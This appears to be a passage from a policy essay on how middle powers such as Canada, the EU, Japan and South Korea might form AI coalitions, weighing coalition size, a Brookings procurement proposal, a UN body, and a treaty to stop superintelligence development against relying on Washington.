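Canada is in a trade war with the United States, so a separate deal might be worth only 2, which alone would lower the required chance to 40%. But Canada is also more exposed to American retaliation than most countries, so a failed coalition might leave it worse off than if it had never joined. If *a* is −2, the required chance rises to 57%. Given these numbers, Carney's enthusiasm for coalitions makes sense, as does his willingness to let the United States lead one.

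The United Arab Emirates dealt with Washington alone in 2025 and got it to change its plans for chip exports. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, considered this the only serious AI diplomacy by a middle power up to then. Most other middle powers barely reacted when the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for access to chips, and Leicht thinks they underestimated how much access would matter. A government that makes this mistake will undervalue both joining a coalition and making a separate deal, and may do nothing.

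### How large a coalition should be

A small group is easier to trust. The table gives the chance that all the other members stay, assuming each has the same chance of staying and decides independently.

| Number of other members | Each has a 90% chance of staying | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 9 | 39% | 63% | 91% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

With four partners who are each 90% reliable, a country with a separate offer worth 3 should stay, but one with an offer worth 4 should leave. With 20 such partners, a country with either offer should leave. In reality, countries' decisions are not independent, since one departure can prompt a rush of others.

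A coalition can improve these odds if it is able to carry on after losing some members. If a coalition of five can survive the loss of one member, a country's chance of being in a coalition that lasts rises from 66% to 95%. A coalition of 21 reaches 96% if it can survive losing any four. That might be realistic for a shared set of tests, where most members contribute similar work, but a coalition making a supply-chain threat couldn't realistically lose the Netherlands, because it is the only country that can withhold EUV machines.

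Brookings proposes that a few governments and companies start by paying for a project around Japan's robotics initiative, Noetra. Members would contribute money, energy, data or orders in return for access to shared computing and intellectual property. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so that no single government could dominate or block the others. Members could still work with American or Chinese companies, but they would lose their benefits if they stopped contributing.

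These rules give members more to lose by leaving, which is what the payoff example suggests a coalition needs. Brookings draws the same lesson from two European projects. Airbus had capital, customers with binding orders and a company responsible for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X, an attempt to build a European cloud and data network, had little capital and no single party responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. But the members of a small group will mostly be rich countries. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call partly for access to expertise, and a group based on contributions might exclude them.

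A UN body would include them and have a stronger claim to set rules for everyone, but it is the slowest option. The September signatories asked UN members only to "explore" an institution. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea, but the United States and China, whose developers matter most, have not endorsed it. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials were already discussing a separate channel that week. Without the two countries' cooperation, a UN institution could publish standards and train evaluators, but it could not inspect the largest data centres.

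Carney prefers groups formed around single issues, which fit how governments already behave. Singapore can help lead joint testing without joining a European buying scheme, and Britain can exchange cyber warnings with Canada without signing the September call. Each commitment is small, so a country gives up less if it stays in after its partners leave. But these groups are weaker in bargaining. A group that only tests models has nothing to withhold, and one that controls chipmaking equipment may not include the countries that most need access. Single-issue groups therefore suit testing and incident reporting better than a confrontation with Washington.

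### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

One proposal is for middle powers to form a binding treaty to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. It assumes that neither country will cooperate at first, whereas a separate draft treaty on the same subject would put the two in charge and depends on their agreement from the start.

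The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, a country would risk little by signing. This is the best feature of the design because it addresses the assurance problem. No country has to confront a superpower before enough others have joined.

The population requirement is much harder to meet than the GDP one. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea together have more than a quarter of world GDP but only about 9% of the world's population. The 20 countries that first signed the September call have about 6% of the population. The treaty would need India, or several other very populous countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

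Treaty members would accept verification of their own AI work and limit trade with non-members, restricting exports of AI hardware and software and imports of AI services. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. If a country outside the treaty crossed agreed limits on AI research, penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act at once so that the country could not concentrate its retaliation on one of them. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

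The drafters hope that pressure would grow with membership, until each superpower might prefer joining and helping to restrain the other over facing isolation. They justify such severe measures by arguing that whoever first automates AI research would gain a lead that could only grow, and might come to dominate every other country. If they are right, a middle power that relies on a friendly superpower is risking its independence. That premise is uncertain, because open-weight developers stayed within months of the leaders through 2026, though this may not continue once AI does most of the research.

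The trade rules would also conflict with what most middle powers want now. Until the United States joined, a Canadian hospital or a Dutch security team could lose American AI services because of its own government's treaty. The loss would be early and certain, but the benefit would depend on changing policy in Washington and Beijing. In the payoff example, *a* would be far below zero for a country left in a failing treaty, so a government would need to be very confident in its partners before joining.

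The self-defence clause is the most dangerous part. The UN Charter allows states to defend themselves against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run qualifies. Both targets have nuclear weapons. An explicit threat of force might persuade them to negotiate, but it might equally make them see the treaty's members as enemies. The drafters also concede that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close. The treaty would therefore have to work early, when most governments are least convinced they need it.

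### American leadership or a choice of partners

Governments also have good reason to follow Washington instead. American companies have the models that defenders and testers need, and only the US government can promise not to block access to them. At a G7 lunch, Amodei said that cooperation should include structured access to frontier models and joint work on cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Such an arrangement could help a Norwegian power company sooner than a UN body could. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the same lunch that Europe's use of the best models was in both sides' interest.

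Amodei and Hassabis also represent companies that want foreign customers, but that does not make the argument wrong. The stronger objection is that membership of Pax Silica did not protect allies from Washington's June order. While the president opposes safety standards, a US-led group might also produce weak ones. At the Ottawa event in June, a policy advocate said that employees of American AI companies had privately asked middle powers to do more, because the employees did not trust their own government to act in good faith.

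Brookings instead proposes that middle powers preserve their ability to choose between the United States and China. They would keep buying from American companies and use Chinese open-weight models where that was safe, but maintain enough capacity of their own to refuse a bad offer. Its most practical suggestion is that public authorities in the EU, Japan and South Korea reserve part of their purchasing budgets for one another's systems, which would give suppliers a market without a new subsidy. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year. Trade rules limit such preferences, though Brookings thinks security exceptions would allow some of them.

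Brookings expects Washington to push back even against a modest coalition. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use security ties to discourage countries from joining. Brookings still favours continued cooperation with Washington where interests coincide, for instance in resisting Chinese pressure on minerals.

This is more convincing than choosing one side, provided that Washington does not demand exclusivity. Washington offers a country a separate deal partly to keep it out of other groups, so a country that gave up the right to join them would lose its main reason to expect good terms. Without a possible coalition, the offer might fall from 3 to 1. So even governments that intend to deal alone benefit when others keep a coalition going, and each has a reason to leave the effort and risk to someone else.
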